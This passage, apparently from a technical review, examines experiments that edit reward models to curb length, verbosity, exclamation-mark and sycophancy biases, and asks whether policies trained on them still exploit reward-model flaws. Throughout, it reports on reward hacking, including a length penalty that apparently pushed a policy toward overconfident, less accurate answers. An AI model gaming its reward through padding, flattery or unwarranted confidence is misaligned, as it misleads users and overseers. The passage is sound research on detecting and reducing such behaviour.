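| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 32.8% → 36.4% |
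| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 71.5% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 68.3% → 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | 71.9% → 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | 65.8% → 65.7% |

The average absolute correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04, so the edit carries over to new prompts. The gain in quality is less convincing, because the rise in average GSM8K accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% came entirely from DeBERTa, the old model with a strong length bias. The other four models averaged 69.4% both before and after the edit.

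AllenAI-Llama-8B made worse choices on AlpacaEval after the edit. Before the edit, it slightly favoured shorter replies, which perhaps helped because a very small model's longest replies may often ramble.

The same experiment includes a real correction that passed one check but failed in use. The length calibration by Huang and colleagues cut the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when Fein and colleagues pooled the replies to all the AlpacaEval prompts. But selection compares replies to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation was 0.116, slightly higher than with no correction. GSM8K accuracy fell to 61.2%.

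The correlations in the table have a similar limitation, because they cover all 64 candidates. As the example of four replies shows, the winners can be unusually long or short even when the correlation is near zero. Fein and colleagues ran this test only for length, so nobody knows how their hedging edit affects selection.

### Training on an edited model's labels

Shinoda and colleagues trained policies with DPO for one pass through preference pairs labelled by CIRM-edited reward models. The next table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each reply with one of its own. "Penalty" is the simple length penalty.

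| Policy and labelling model | Length-controlled: unedited | Penalty | CIRM | Raw: unedited | Penalty | CIRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GRM | 37.5% | 44.5% | 41.9% | 47.5% | 40.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, FsfairX | 37.8% | 44.0% | 39.5% | 49.7% | 46.9% | 51.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GRM | 58.8% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 57.2% | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, FsfairX | 55.3% | 61.0% | 57.8% | 58.6% | 54.6% | 60.5% |

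CIRM raised the length-controlled win rate by an average of 2.2 points and the raw win rate by 1.4. The length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.4 points but lowered the raw win rate by 5.3. Which method is better depends on whether the shorter replies left out anything useful, which neither win rate measures directly.

Labels from a reward model with 70 billion parameters gave length-controlled win rates of 40.6% for Llama and 59.0% for Gemma, and raw win rates of 49.6% and 61.5%. Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the small edited models come close to these rates, but the unedited ones were also not far behind. The large model had the best scores on both reward-model benchmarks, so its ordinary results here are further evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs predicts policy quality poorly.

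It's doubtful that the gains with FsfairX came from less bias. CIRM barely changed how often the preferred reply was the longer one (63.2% of pairs before the edit and 63.4% after). Chance may explain part of the gains. When Shinoda and colleagues left out the 100 neurons that CIRM edits for exclamation marks, the Llama policy's length-controlled win rate fell from 39.5% to 37.1%, which is below the result with no edit. Such a large effect from so few neurons suggests that win rates can differ by about two points between training runs.

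With GRM, the edit made the labels less biased. The preferred reply was longer in 51.7% of pairs, down from 54.9%, and had more exclamation marks in 61.9%, down from 67.6%. With the length penalty, the preferred reply was longer in only 25.7% of pairs, which amounts to a strong preference for short replies.

In one case, the length penalty may have replaced one bias with another. Gemma's replies to the MT-Bench questions averaged 0.50 exclamation marks after training on GRM's labels, and 0.66 when the labels included the length penalty. With CIRM the average was 0.49. The increase could easily be noise, because the penalised labels favoured exclamation marks less often than the original ones did, and the penalty caused no increase with FsfairX.

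DPO is also a limited test of an edit, because the reward model labels five replies to each prompt once, before training starts, and never scores the new replies the policy learns to write. The policy therefore gets no feedback that would lead it towards the reward model's remaining flaws. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) has a similar limitation, because its policies also learn from a fixed pool of replies. It changes the coefficients of a rubric-based reward model and fine-tunes a separate policy on the replies each version selects. The prompts and training settings stay the same, which isolates the effect of the changed coefficients well.

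### Reinforcement learning with an edited head

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu and colleagues trained two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, directly on scores from an edited reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each reply from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore length, formatting and tone. Given a separate prompt, it also judged whether the reply was unnecessarily verbose, sycophantic or more confident than its evidence allowed.

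The first test used best-of-N selection. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 16 replies scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, the best of 64 about 2.3, and the best of 256 about 2.8. Each entry below compares the unedited head with the multi-edit version, BIASREDUCER-M.

| N | Qwen: verbose replies | Qwen: quality | Llama: verbose replies | Llama: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
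| 16 | 65% → 55% | 4.84 → 4.97 | 70% → 57% | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| 64 | 64% → 55% | 4.82 → 4.85 | 72% → 57% | 4.54 → 4.58 |
| 256 | 65% → 59% | 4.96 → 4.97 | 74% → 62% | 4.43 → 4.49 |

The edit reduced verbosity at every N, and the selected replies were 25 to 45 words shorter on average. Quality stayed about the same or rose slightly. From 64 to 256 candidates, verbosity rose by four or five points with the edited head and by only one or two with the original. We would expect this if a wider search were starting to get around the edit, but the changes are small, and the difference in word count between the replies selected by the two heads didn't shrink in the same way.

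For reinforcement learning, the team used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several replies to each prompt, and training makes those that score above their group's average more likely. The two runs for each policy had the same starting point, prompts, schedule and drift penalty. After 80 rounds, Claude judged the replies to 100 new prompts.

| Policy | Training | Verbose | Sycophantic | Quality | Words |
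|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 53% | 6% | 4.24 | 274 |
| | Unedited head | 74% | 8% | 4.29 | 331 |
| | Edited head | 58% | 4% | 4.53 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 66% | 6% | 3.85 | 301 |
| | Unedited head | 70% | 11% | 4.02 | 318 |
| | Edited head | 55% | 3% | 4.01 | 291 |

This is the best evidence so far that a head edit can remain effective under some optimisation. Qwen's verbosity rose by 21 points during training with the unedited head, but by only five with the edited head. In both policies, verbosity was 15 or 16 points lower with the edited head, a difference that would be unusual by chance with 100 prompts. The evidence on sycophancy is weaker because it rests on few replies (8 compared with 4 for Qwen, and 11 compared with 3 for Llama).

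However, Liu and colleagues didn't look for new exploits. Verbosity and sycophancy are among the seven attributes BIASREDUCER targets. The judge also checked for unsupported confidence, but the paper doesn't report the results. It also doesn't report changes in formatting or emoji use, or any attempt to read the highest-scoring replies for new exploits. The quality rating is a partial safeguard, since Claude was supposed to mark down replies that were wrong or badly calibrated, but a subtle exploit might fool it as well as the reward model.

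The runs were also short, and results from a single point in training don't show whether quality was still improving or had begun to fall. Even so, these 80 rounds appear to be the longest published test of a policy against an edited reward head.

Liu and colleagues did not test HARVE by selecting or training a policy with an edited model. Such tests are particularly important for HARVE because a policy could exploit the sensitivities that its edits reverse, for example by adding needless caveats to legal answers. RM-Mistral-7B would be a good first model to test, since it has HARVE's highest edit strength (2.50) and the team already has a GRPO set-up for it.

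### A correction that moved the problem

The clearest case of a correction causing a new problem involves a length penalty rather than a head edit. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using the reward model that Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B. It subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds.

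The penalty shortened replies as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change. When the policy was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so ordinary training on this reward model did not cause these changes.

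According to the paper, the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. This fits what Fein and colleagues found in the same reward model, which nearly always scored a direct answer above a hedged one. But the reward model had that preference without the penalty too, and the policy didn't exploit it then. A simpler explanation is that very short answers leave no room for caveats or for working through a question. The penalties were large. At 8 points per 100 tokens, cutting 250 tokens raises the score by about as much as the average gap between right and wrong replies on RewardBench 2.

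A head edit at strength 1 shouldn't push as hard towards short replies, because it removes a reward for length without adding a penalty for each token. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a head edit would have the same effect, only that an unwanted change can appear in a feature nobody targeted, and that testing only on MMLU would have missed it.

The paper also reviews 30 published methods for correcting preference learning and finds that none reports the evidence needed to certify that it removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. It recommends testing with at least two starting policies, under best-of-N or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together with correctness. The BIASREDUCER experiments come close to this standard because they use two policies and both kinds of test, but they lack results for confidence, which is a serious gap.

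### The scale of the scores

An edit can also change reinforcement learning just by making the scores larger or smaller. If it multiplies every score difference by c and the drift penalty stays fixed, the ideal policy becomes proportional to

π₀ × exp(c r / β)

which is the same as keeping the old scores and changing the penalty to β / c.

The hedging edit by Fein and colleagues cut Skywork-Llama-8B's average score gap to about a quarter of its original size, so the penalty acts about four times as strongly. If two replies start out equally likely, one scores 8 points higher, and β is 4, the ideal policy writes the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time. If the edit shrinks the lead to 2 points, the policy writes that reply 62% of the time.

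A policy trained with the edited model may therefore show less reward hacking only because training changed it less. But weaker training can't explain all of the BIASREDUCER results. Llama's verbosity fell from 66% before training to 55%, whereas a policy that had only changed less would have stayed near 66%. Standard GRPO also divides the scores in each group by their standard deviation, which cancels any uniform change of scale.

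That division can also amplify any flaws the edit leaves in the reward model. Suppose a deleted direction supplied three quarters of the variance in a group's scores and varied independently of everything else. Removing it halves the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation doubles the weight of every other feature, including any flawed ones. The drift penalty is no stronger than before, so training pushes the policy harder toward exploiting those flaws.

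Restoring the original scale by hand has the same effect. Multiplying Skywork-Llama-8B's edited scores by four would make every remaining flaw count for four times as many points. Leaving the scores unscaled keeps those flaws at their old value but makes training weaker overall. A fair comparison would train policies with both heads at several values of β, measure how far each policy has moved from its starting point, and compare quality and bias between policies that have moved equally far.
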